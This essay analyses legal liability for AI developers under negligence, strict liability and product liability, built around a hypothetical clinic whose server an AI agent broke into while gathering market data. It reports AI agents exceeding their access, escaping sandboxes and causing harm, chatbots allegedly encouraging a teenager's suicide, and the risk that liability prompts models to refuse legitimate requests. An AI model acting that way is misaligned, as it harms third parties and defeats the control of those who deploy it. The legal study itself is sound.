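The weak point is the inference, because its strength depends on how much care reduces harm. Suppose that careless developers' agents break into a server four times in every billion tasks and careful developers' agents do so twice. If careless developers run a quarter of all tasks, they cause only 40% of the break-ins, so any given break-in more likely came from a careful developer's agent. If better methods cut the careful developers' rate to one in five billion tasks, careless developers' share of the break-ins rises to 87%. The inference is therefore weakest when victims need it most, while nobody knows how to make agents reliable.

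The second part of Ramakrishnan's argument avoids some of this problem. A gross malfunction suggests that the developer either missed a serious risk it could have detected or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. The second possibility helps the victim only if releasing a model can itself be careless.

### Proving that the carelessness made a difference

The claimant must also show that the developer's specific carelessness caused the injury. If the developer skimped on testing, the clinic has to show that proper testing would probably have prevented this break-in. Gabriel Weil argues that this requirement will defeat many claims, because nobody can trace what an opaque model did back to a test missed months earlier.

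In the economic example, standard precautions cut the risk from 10% to 4%, so they would prevent six in ten of the accidents that happen without them. A victim of a developer that skipped them can argue that they would probably have prevented the accident. The alignment research cuts the risk from 4% to 2.5%, so it would prevent fewer than four in ten of the remaining accidents. Even if a court found it careless to omit the research, the developer could answer that the accident would probably have happened anyway. Under the ordinary rule, without evidence about the particular accident, a developer owes nothing for omitting a precaution that removes half of the risk or less, however worthwhile the precaution is. This rule and the court's inability to observe alignment research are both reasons why negligence does little to encourage it.

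Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the rules of proof when those rules would shut out a whole category of deserving claimants. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. But jurors know from experience how people respond to warnings, whereas they have no experience of how a model would have behaved after different training.

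### Whether a release can itself be careless

Weil's larger objection concerns models that nobody knows how to make safe. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026), an unpublished manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that courts in negligence cases examine the precautions a company took while doing something, not its decision to do it. When a failure comes from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", he concludes, a court cannot point to any reasonable precaution that the developer left out, so the victim gets nothing.

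This is the problem of activity levels from the economic model. Ramakrishnan's first answer is that releasing a dangerous model can be described as "too much releasing", but just as naturally as a lack of care in the business of developing models. Jury instructions do not include this distinction. Jurors must decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, and Ramakrishnan doubts that they would sympathise with a company that released a model knowing it might do something terrible, then argued that nobody could have predicted what. Such a defence might even lead to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when a defendant's conduct is outrageous.

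He also argues that courts do not question certain choices, such as a driver's decision to take the scenic route, because society accepts them. Society has no comparable custom of accepting the release of an AI system that might attack people's computers.

The cases he cites support him to varying degrees. The strongest is *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court considered a claim over a woman who had taken the diet drug Redux and later died of a lung disease. The court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone". To meet that duty, the company would have to keep the drug off the market, because a better warning or a cleaner factory would not be enough. Weil says negligence cannot reach this kind of decision.

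*Bolton v. Stone* (1951) is weaker support. Lord Reid said that if a club cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all. But the club won the case, which was brought by a woman hit by a ball from the ground, because the risk was so small. Balls had flown out of the ground perhaps six times in 30 years. A passage in the third *Restatement* also supports the opposite view. Under it, when a claimant argues that merely making a product was negligent, a court may weigh the wider social concerns and rule that the manufacturer had no duty.

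So Weil is wrong that negligence law can't condemn a release, but it is much less certain that courts often will. With a drug, a court can consider a few known uses, on which a regulator has usually gathered evidence. A general-purpose model may have hundreds of millions of users, and the court would have to weigh everything they gain from it against everything that might go wrong. Few popular models would meet the standard of being "too harmful to be used by anyone". Judges would also have a strong reason for caution, because a verdict that the model should never have been released would apply to every other victim of that model.

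The clinic seems more likely to succeed with the narrower claim that the developer was careless to release this agent with unrestricted web access after tests had shown it breaking into servers. This claim also solves the problem of causation, because the agent would not have been on the web without the release.

In every case Ramakrishnan found over a model's dangerous behaviour, the developer pleaded that it had taken reasonable precautions, and no developer pleaded that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. This shows which defence developers think will appeal to a jury. It is weak evidence about autonomous agents, because the early suits mostly concern chatbots that talked to vulnerable people, where a claimant can easily think of precautions the developer could have taken.

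Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against a civil claim by arguing that the system acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known of these suits shows how much a claimant can allege before seeing the developer's files. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, and in August they sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court for negligence, product defects and other wrongs. They say the chatbot encouraged him and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation.

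According to Ramakrishnan's summary of this and similar complaints, the claimants also allege that chief executive Sam Altman moved the launch of the model, GPT-4o, to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google product by one day. They say this squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for testing.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model passed. It also says that ChatGPT urged the boy to seek help more than 100 times, that he had considered suicide before he began using it, and that he broke the terms of use. OpenAI disputes breach with the claims about testing, and mostly disputes causation with the others.

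The alleged failure to act on flagged conversations is easier to connect to the death than the allegedly hurried launch. The parents can explain fairly simply what would have happened if the software had ended the conversations it flagged, or alerted someone. To rely on the hurried launch, they need to show that several more weeks of testing would have uncovered this behaviour and that OpenAI would have corrected it.

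Ramakrishnan, whose article appeared in the second half of 2026, cites only the complaint and the answer, which give each side's account and not a court's findings. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another suit over a teenager's suicide, got a little further. A federal judge in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss the main claims, but the parties settled it in January 2026, together with four similar cases, before any jury decided whether the developer had been careless.

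Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on a single day in November 2025. A suit filed that December is closer to the clinic's position because the victim was a third party. The estate of a woman killed by her son says that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him. Even so, the claimants in that suit knew which chatbot was involved and had a record of conversations, while the clinic would start with a damaged server and whatever its own logs captured.

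### Laws that would change the standard

American legislators have proposed both stricter and looser standards of fault. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, according to their press release, carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced.

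Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley had earlier spoken of liability for "reckless" design. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than negligence. The terms that the Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) describes in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* are easier for victims to meet. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that a developer faces criminal and civil liability if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An agent's operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

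After 2026, no leading developer could claim not to know that its agents could hack, so nearly every case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. That is a negligence standard, but under the statute, repair costs and revenue lost to an interruption of service are already recoverable. The clinic could therefore avoid the rule against purely economic claims, though it would still have to identify the missing safeguard.

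A second federal proposal, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty to design the most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and a government power to block releases. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote in mid-September that nobody had yet published a text. Such a power would let officials, rather than juries, answer Weil's hardest question, and they could do so before anyone got hurt. The draft would also override state AI laws.

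The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February 2026 as Senate Bill 3444, would instead protect some developers even when they were careless. The developer of a frontier model (one trained with very large amounts of computing power) would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and to have followed the protocol before release. A critical harm involves at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, caused through certain weapons or by an AI system acting autonomously in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

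The clinic's $2 million falls far below that threshold, so the bill would not affect its claim. Oddly, a merely careless developer with the right documents would owe $900 million for $900 million of damage but nothing for $1 billion of damage. The developer also writes its own protocol. The bill lists the topics the protocol must cover but sets no minimum level of safety for the model.

California and New York require similar documents without offering immunity in exchange. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. Only public authorities can enforce these laws, but a claimant can use them as evidence of what a careful developer does. Ramakrishnan notes that the findings in the California act refer to developers "taking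 due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

In many states, breaking a safety statute automatically counts as negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident. The clinic would struggle to use this rule because SB 53 covers catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage. Evidence that the developer broke a promise in its own published framework would probably persuade a jury more, because the developer has already said that the precaution was feasible and that it would take it.

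The European Commission tried to fix the problem of proof with its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022. The directive kept fault as the basis of liability but would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken the duty of care at issue. If a claimant established fault, showed that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, and showed that the output caused the damage, the court would also have presumed that the fault caused the output. The company could have rebutted both presumptions.

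The second presumption would have changed the result on causation in the alignment research example, because a victim would have had to show only that the lack of research was reasonably likely to have influenced what the agent did, not that the research would probably have prevented the accident. But the victim would still have had to establish a breach of a legal duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, and no European law requires a particular amount of alignment research. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Each member state's law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

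### What the clinic's claim is worth

Suppose the clinic must persuade a court to allow a claim for its financial losses, prove breach and prove causation, and its lawyers give each a 60% chance. If these are independent, the clinic has about a 22% chance of winning, and its $2 million claim has an expected value of $432,000. Lawyers and experts would cost $600,000, and American claimants usually pay these costs even if they win. The clinic therefore does not sue, and a developer that can work this out has little reason to offer a settlement.

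Ramakrishnan's two reforms might raise the first chance to 90% and the second to 80%. The claim would then be worth $864,000, so suing would make sense even if the costs stayed the same.

The patient can establish a duty of care without difficulty, so the chance of winning is 36% even without the reforms. But the patient needs the same experts, and would lose money on average by suing alone over an injury worth less than about $1.7 million. The malfunction doctrine would lower that threshold to $1.25 million.

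## Strict liability: paying for harm whatever care was taken

Under strict liability, the clinic would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Most advocates of strict liability for AI developers are asking courts or legislatures to add frontier models to the few unusually dangerous activities the rule already covers.

### Monkeys, reservoirs and dynamite

The rule for animals is the oldest. In *May v. Burdett* (1846), an English court held a monkey's owner liable for a bite, although the woman it bit had not accused him of guarding it carelessly. He knew that it bit people, so he kept it at his own risk. American law still holds owners of wild animals strictly liable. Dog owners were traditionally strictly liable only if they knew that their particular dog was dangerous, though many states now have stricter statutes. A developer whose own tests show an agent breaking into servers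 seems to be in much the same position as an owner who knows that his dog bites.

In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. They failed to seal some old mine shafts beneath it, and the water burst through into a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he was liable because anyone who keeps something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the damage when it does. In *The Legal Standard of “Strict Liability” Could Help Rein in AI*, Desai (2026) starts from this case and thinks a lawyer could use its principle against a company that loses control of software it built to stay in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of a computer or network.

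Blasting is the standard American example. In *Spano v. Perini* (1969), contractors set off 194 sticks of dynamite at a construction site in Brooklyn and damaged a garage 125 feet away. The garage's owner did not try to prove carelessness. New York's highest court held the contractors liable anyway, reasoning that even if they had every right to blast, they should bear the cost of the damage rather than their neighbour.

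### The Restatement's test

The third *Restatement* treats an activity as abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Under the official comments, a risk can be highly significant because harm is very likely or because it would be very severe. A judge, not a jury, decides whether an activity qualifies.

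Many state courts still follow the second *Restatement*, which lists six factors for courts to weigh. One is the activity's value to the community, so judges in those states can consider external benefits directly. The third *Restatement* dropped that factor.

The reference to reasonable care excludes many activities that sound alarming. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical in a Chicago suburb, and the railway tried to recover nearly $1 million of clean-up costs from the chemical's shipper. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because the leak probably resulted from bad maintenance or handling, which negligence law can deal with.

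Even when an activity qualifies, the doctrine has limits that matter for AI. It covers physical harm to people and property, not purely economic loss. It does not protect people who approach the danger for some benefit, which probably excludes most users but not third parties. The harm must also be of the type that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), the noise of distant blasting frightened a farmer's mink into killing their young. The court denied strict liability because blasting is considered dangerous for its flying rocks and shock waves, not for frightening animals.

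### Applying the test to frontier models

The incidents of 2026 make it hard to argue that the risk of escape is unforeseeable. Desai adds that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it devoted many pages to extraordinary risks that its frontier models could pose. Securities lawyers encourage companies to list every conceivable risk, so the filing is not quite an admission, but a judge would surely consider it.

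A claimant would find it harder to show that the risk of physical harm is highly significant. Neither the agent in the Medicare portal nor the false tip to the Philadelphia police hurt anyone. The claimant would have to argue that even a small chance of an engineered epidemic or a failed power grid is enough because the harm would be so severe. A court can look up how often dynamite injures bystanders, but for an AI catastrophe it would have only forecasts, on which experts disagree widely.

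The claimant must also show that the risk remains even when reasonable care is taken. The clinic therefore has to argue that even careful developers cannot make agents safe, while arguing in its negligence claim that a firewall would have kept the agent off its server. American procedure allows it to plead both, but evidence for one will tend to weaken the other. Likewise, if the developer answers the strict liability claim by proving that ordinary precautions work, the jury may ask why they failed this time.

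Common use also counts against strict liability. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models, so AI looks about as common as driving. The usual reply is that the dangerous activity is training and releasing frontier models, which only a handful of companies do. But the comments to the third *Restatement* count electricity supply as common, even though usually only one company supplies a town, because wires reach nearly every building and almost everybody benefits. A popular chatbot fits that description fairly well.

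The objection is much weaker when the public cannot use the model. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal was for internal use only, so people in Australia bore the risk without getting any benefit from it. Desai similarly suggests that lawyers could make a strong case when the rogue AI is not available to most people.

An activity can also leave the category. In the early years of aviation, many American states made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground. As flying became safer and more familiar, most of those states repealed their statutes, and most courts now require proof of negligence. Something similar could happen with AI agents, though familiarity alone would be a poor reason for it. Shavell argues in a 2018 article that restricting strict liability to uncommon activities is a mistake, because the economic reasons for strict liability do not depend on how common an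 activity is.

So a judge could rule for either side, and a ruling for the claimant would go well beyond the existing cases. Weil, the leading advocate of applying the doctrine to AI, acknowledges that treating software development as abnormally dangerous would significantly extend strict liability, but he thinks the extension fits the doctrine's purpose.

### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier developers to people who set off dynamite or keep a pet tiger, because all three do something uncommon that creates large risks for others even when they are careful.

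Weil's most important argument for strict liability, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), is that nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI system reliably safe. Courts in negligence cases would require only well-established precautions, and no set of those is enough, so progress depends on somebody inventing better ones. A developer that must pay for every accident has a reason to look for them. Weil thinks neither negligence nor regulation gives it the same incentive, since a regulator can require only the methods it knows about.

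This is the hidden-care argument from the economic model, applied to precautions that do not yet exist. The argument is strong, but a developer keeps only part of the gain from a new safety method because competitors can copy it, so even strict liability will probably lead to too little of this research. Weil accepts this and also recommends prizes and public funding for safety research.

A second argument for strict liability is that fault is hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls proof of negligence or a defect an "impossible burden" for victims. That is an overstatement, given how much the Raine family could allege before seeing OpenAI's files. Difficulty of proof also does not by itself require strict liability, since Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine and the European presumptions would both ease the burden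 while letting a careful developer win. They would help victims less when an accident happened despite reasonable care, because there would be no carelessness to presume.

The third argument is that whoever imposes a risk should bear it. Economists often prefer to tax harmful activities, but Weil argues that liability suits AI better. Carbon dioxide suits a tax because every ton does roughly the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, nobody can say in advance how much danger a developer's decision adds, but people can often trace the harm afterwards, which is when liability is decided.

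Many people who reject the economics still find the third argument fair. But according to *Just Strict Liability*, scholars who see tort as a matter of justice between two people have never identified what is unjust about reasonably creating an extraordinary danger, and have ended up treating strict liability as a policy tool. The article warns that officials can then classify activities they favour as ordinary dangers, which subsidises those activities by holding them only to the more lenient negligence rule.

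Weil would rather have legislatures adopt the rule than wait for judges. He argues that developers change their behaviour when they expect to pay, and that a statute could create that expectation at once, while litigation could take years. He has since linked the argument to the 2026 incidents in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), which argues for changes that would make companies answer both for how their systems behave and for catastrophic risks. Roll Call reported that, at the Senate hearing on AI hacking, Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, though he praised the flexibility of the existing common law.

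### The ARCH Act

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes but not for smaller accidents.

A frontier developer is a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The number is in square brackets, so each state can choose its own. The bill applies this threshold to the company, although the institute's summary describes it as applying to the model. The bill therefore still covers a developer that builds a smaller model after exceeding the threshold once, but it does not cover a company that has never exceeded it,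 however dangerous that company's product.

To count as a frontier model, a system must handle at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing catastrophic harm. The bill sets out four kinds of catastrophe:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else vital to the state's security, economy or health
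- more than $1 billion of property damage

The bill adds up the deaths and injuries caused by all of one developer's models over any 12 months, so they need not come from a single event. This makes it much broader than its title suggests. For example, if a court found that a company's chatbots had contributed to suicides, the families could rely on strict liability only if there were at least 100 such deaths within 12 months.

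Illinois Senate Bill 3444 has nearly the same thresholds as the ARCH Act but the opposite result. For harm above those thresholds, the Illinois bill protects a developer with the right documents unless it was reckless, while the ARCH Act makes the developer pay even if it was careful. The bills reflect different views of catastrophic risk, which can be seen as the risk most likely to bankrupt a useful industry or the one victims are least able to bear.

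The ARCH Act would bar any defence that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. It would also bar states from treating an AI model as a legal person, so a company could not blame the model and leave the victim to sue a defendant that owns nothing. California's statute lets developers argue that the harm was not foreseeable, but the ARCH Act would rule out most versions of that argument.

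Its central provision declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity, so victims would not have to satisfy the *Restatement*'s test. Where several frontier developers contributed to a model, the victim could recover full damages from any one of them. Deployers, users, universities and suppliers of computing power would be exempt, though other laws would still apply to them. A developer could not force a victim into private arbitration or use its contracts to make a deployer reimburse it. Victims could sue for up to six years after they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. This would have helped an agency that did not know about a break-in for nearly twelve weeks. A state's attorney general could also seek civil penalties.

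The bill has a separate rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify because the developer has published the numbers that make the model work. The developer is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by the model or anything derived from it within five years of release. Developers cannot recall the copies or monitor how people use them, so the rule may discourage companies from publishing their most capable models, which the institute would presumably regard as a benefit. The time limit is harder to justify on safety grounds, since a downloaded model works just as well in its sixth year, but without one a company could face new claims indefinitely.

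Even this provision would not cover all the harm from publishing a model. Weil gives the example of Chinese laboratories learning from a model Meta has released, which leads OpenAI to rush out something dangerous to stay ahead. No court would make Meta pay for the resulting harm.

The bill would apply wherever the catastrophe happened, so long as people could access the model from within the state. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas, defended a proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulations, and has argued that separate state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil (2025) responds to Frazier in *The Case for AI Liability*. The bill's compute threshold partly addresses the concern about smaller developers, because few of them will ever carry out a training run that large, but it would not stop the states from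 passing 50 slightly different versions of the law.

### The CLAIM Act

Lori Trahan's proposal in the House of Representatives is aimed at AI agents. It is called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service, *Trahan Unveils CLAIM Act Discussion Draft to Hold AI Developers Accountable*, 2026). Trahan released it on 7 October 2026 as a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

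The draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says* (2026). This is the main difference from Hawley and Murphy's bill, under which a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing. Wu says the draft would clarify what developers owe when their agents cause harm.

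Going by these descriptions, liability depends on what an agent did, not on how many people died, which would suit the clinic far better than the ARCH Act does. How much the clinic could recover would depend on how the final text defines harm. If it covers only physical injury and property damage, the patient would benefit, but the clinic would still bear most of its loss. The definition of a developer also matters, because a deployer that has retrained a licensed model could plausibly count as one.

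The Trump administration prefers existing liability law, so the draft has little chance of becoming law soon. Its prospects may improve a little in the next Congress, because several winning candidates in the November midterms had promised to regulate AI, as Desai notes.

### The European proposals

The European Parliament voted for strict liability in October 2020, by 626 votes to 25. Only the European Commission can formally propose EU legislation, so the vote was a request, with a draft regulation attached. The draft would have made operators of high-risk AI systems liable for any harm those systems caused, even if the operators had taken due care or the system had acted autonomously. It made an exception for harm caused by events wholly outside anyone's control, such as natural disasters.

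The draft defined an operator as whoever controlled the risk of running the system and benefited from running it. This was usually the deployer, but it could also be a company that shaped the technology and provided ongoing support for it, as the developer of a licensed model often does. Operators would have had to carry insurance. In return, the draft capped their liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or for serious non-physical harm that led to a provable financial loss.

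The draft applied strict liability only to systems on an official list. The operator of any other system would have been liable unless it proved that it was not at fault. An agent that gathers market data would probably not have been on the list, so the clinic could have relied only on this presumption of fault.

The Commission chose fault-based liability in its proposed 2022 directive and left strict liability to a later review. After the Commission gave up on the directive in 2025, the Italian law professor Andrea Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk systems in a study commissioned by the Parliament's legal affairs committee. He argued that fault-based rules would leave victims with complicated claims and results that differ between member states. No legislation has followed.

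### Paying for what users do

Suppose a criminal gets a model to write the code for an attack on a hospital. Under the ARCH Act, the developer would pay if the disaster were large enough, even though the criminal intended it and the model only helped. The institute's main example is a model that helps somebody develop a bioweapon. Critics say this liability makes the developer an insurer of other people's crimes. It also gives the developer an incentive to refuse legitimate requests, which worries Ramakrishnan.

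American law on this point is divided. Courts have generally declined to treat the sale of guns as an abnormally dangerous activity. In *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corp.* (1985), a federal appeals court applying Louisiana law declined partly because selling a gun does not itself injure anyone. But in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives storage site outside Anchorage and blew up about 80,000 pounds of explosives to hide the theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. Alaska's highest court ruled that the companies responsible for the site were strictly liable, because the thieves' act was not unusual enough to excuse them.

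The difference may be control. A gun maker has no influence over a pistol after selling it, while the explosives companies could have used stronger doors. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is closer to the explosives companies, because it sees each request and can refuse it. A developer that has published its model's weights is more like the gun maker. Misuse is also a weak ground for strict liability under the *Restatement*'s test, which requires a risk that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care, because terrorists are not taking reasonable care. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security as saying that it remains unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they tell models to do.

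A legislature could exclude misuse from strict liability. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, introduced in 2025, would have made developers strictly liable to non-users when a model did something that would be a tort or a crime if a human did it, but only if the user neither intended nor could reasonably have anticipated that conduct. This rule would cover the clinic but not the hospital attack or the bioweapon. The bioweapon is the case that worries the institute most, and a terrorist will not be able to pay the victims.

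### Deciding which models are dangerous

Computing power is a crude measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation, and a company can train a small model to imitate a large one. The ARCH Act tries to correct for this by requiring that the model be capable of causing a catastrophe, but there is no agreed test for that capability. Once 100 people have died, their families can cite the deaths as proof that the model was capable of it, but a developer has little guidance before release.

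Vagueness about which models are covered does less damage in a strict liability statute than in a licensing law. If a licensing official wrongly classifies a harmless model as dangerous, its developer may have to delay the release or abandon it. Under strict liability, the developer of a wrongly covered model owes almost nothing, because the model hurts nobody, though it may have to pay for legal advice and somewhat more for insurance. Leaving out a dangerous model is the worse mistake, and the compute threshold makes that mistake likely as smaller models improve.

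### One rule for many uses

The same model may write poems, check a tax return and run an agent with internet access. Weil answers that liability is naturally proportional to risk, so a developer whose model writes poems will pay very little. The limit from the mink case would also narrow liability. If a court found frontier models abnormally dangerous because they can escape human control, strict liability would not cover bad tax advice.

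The answer works less well where AI replaces a person who is liable only for negligence. Suppose doctors miss a fatal disease in 20 of every 10,000 patients, and courts would find them careless in five of those cases. A model misses it in ten. Under general strict liability, the developer compensates ten families, while the doctors would have compensated five. The safer option carries twice the liability, so hospitals may stay with the doctors. This is worse than the ordinary problem of external benefits, because the rule itself favours the more dangerous option.

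Making the doctors strictly liable would remove the distortion, but no legislature is likely to do that for the sake of AI. Rhode Island's approach is more practical. Under it, liability depends on whether the model's conduct would have been negligent in a human, so the developer would not be liable for an error that a competent doctor might have made. The developer would still be liable for the break-in at the clinic, since a human researcher who did the same thing would have committed a tort.

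Weil argues more generally that the objection from external benefits succeeds only if liability would reduce those benefits by more than it reduces the danger, and if the government has no better way to reward them than the subsidies on which Congress already spends billions of dollars. He expects a developer that can cut the danger without giving up much of the benefit to do so rather than withdraw the product. He is probably right about agents, which a developer can often contain without making them much less useful, but he is less convincing about medical advice, where the risk and the benefit come from the same answer.

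### What strict liability would do for the clinic

The clinic would get nothing from the ARCH Act's main provision. Its $2 million loss is far below the $1 billion threshold for property damage, only one patient was hurt, and a single clinic's server is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. Most of the loss is also cancelled appointments and overtime, and the bill counts only damage to property. If $200,000 of each clinic's loss qualified, the same developer's agents would have to cause the same harm at more than 5,000 clinics within a year to pass the threshold. Injuries to patients could trigger the provision sooner, because 500 serious injuries in a year are enough.

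If the $100 million of harm that the developer's agent might cause in the economic example were all property damage, the ARCH Act would not apply, and negligence law would give the developer no more reason than before to fund the $1 million of alignment research.

The bill declares frontier development abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law", and that sentence sets no minimum level of harm. Since the bill also preserves all existing claims, the patient could argue that ordinary strict liability now applies to physical injuries of any size. The institute's summary, however, describes the activity as ultra-hazardous only when a catastrophe results, and a court might well prefer that reading.

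A general strict liability rule for agents would raise the value of the clinic's claim. Under negligence, the clinic had to win on three issues with a 60% chance on each, so its claim was worth $432,000 and would have cost $600,000 to bring. Under strict liability, it would not have to prove breach, and to prove causation it would have to show only that this agent broke in, not that better testing would have stopped it. If that raises the chance on causation to 90%, the claim is worth $1.08 million. If the statute also covers financial loss, the claim is worth $1.8 million. The case should also cost less to bring, because nobody needs an expert on how the model was trained. Even at the old cost, the patient's claim would be worth bringing for an injury valued at about $670,000 or more, compared with $1.7 million under negligence.

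## Product liability: paying when the AI system was defective

In a product liability claim, the patient would have to prove that the agent was defective but not that the developer was careless. This puts product liability between negligence and strict liability, and how close it comes to either depends on what a court counts as a defect.

American courts developed the modern rules for factory goods. In *Escola*, where a Coca-Cola bottle exploded, Justice Roger Traynor argued that the bottler should pay even without evidence of negligence, but no other justice joined his opinion. The same court adopted his view in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), where a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and hit a man in the head, and most other states followed.

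### Three kinds of defect

A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The manufacturer pays for the resulting harm no matter how good its quality control was. A **design defect** is a danger in the design, so every unit has it. A **failure to warn** makes a product defective when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the danger.

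Manufacturing defects should be rare in AI, because every copy of a model is identical. But a claimant could argue that no developer intends its agent to break into clinics, so a break-in departs from the intended design and the developer must pay however careful it was. The developer would answer that it released exactly the model it meant to release, and that any flaw is in every copy. Courts will probably side with the developer, since the claimant's argument would turn almost any misbehaviour into a manufacturing defect.

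Warnings mostly protect users. A developer can warn a deployer that the agent sometimes gets around access controls, and the deployer may then restrict the agent, but a clinic that the agent harms will never see the warning.

### Two tests for a bad design

Most disputes about AI will therefore concern design, for which American states use two main tests. Under the **risk-utility test**, courts weigh a design's dangers against its benefits, usually by considering whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer at an acceptable cost. This is nearly the Hand formula, with the cost of the alternative design as the burden of precaution, so Ramakrishnan describes the test as close to negligence.

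California makes the test easier for claimants. Under the jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, a claimant must prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, so the developer loses if neither side can explain much about how the model works.

Under the **consumer-expectations test**, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. The claimant does not need to identify a better design, and the developer cannot avoid liability by proving that nobody knew how to build one. That brings the test close to strict liability. California limits it to accidents that jurors can judge from everyday experience. This arguably includes an agent breaking into a clinic's computer systems when asked for market data, because jurors can tell without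 an engineer's help that the customer did not expect it.

The test can work badly for third parties. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of the fertilizer in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the design claim because the victims could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan objects that the court should have used the expectations of the people injured instead. A developer could use the court's reasoning to defend an aggressive agent if the customer had wanted one.

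The choice of test also affects whether a developer funds alignment research that a court cannot assess, such as the $1 million programme in the economic example. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must prove that the research would have produced a safer design, so the developer has little reason to fund it. The developer does save money by funding it under the consumer-expectations test, because it pays for a surprising break-in whatever research it did, but it has no such incentive for dangers that consumers already expect.

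### A safer design for a trained model

An engineer can show a jury a stronger bracket or a better-placed fuel tank, but it is less clear what the alternative to an AI model would be. Ramakrishnan points out that developers find a model's weights through an automated search rather than design them. He accepts that the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, is a design choice. But he thinks asking jurors about an "alternative design" will confuse them if the developer's real failing was that it tested too little and missed a dangerous tendency.

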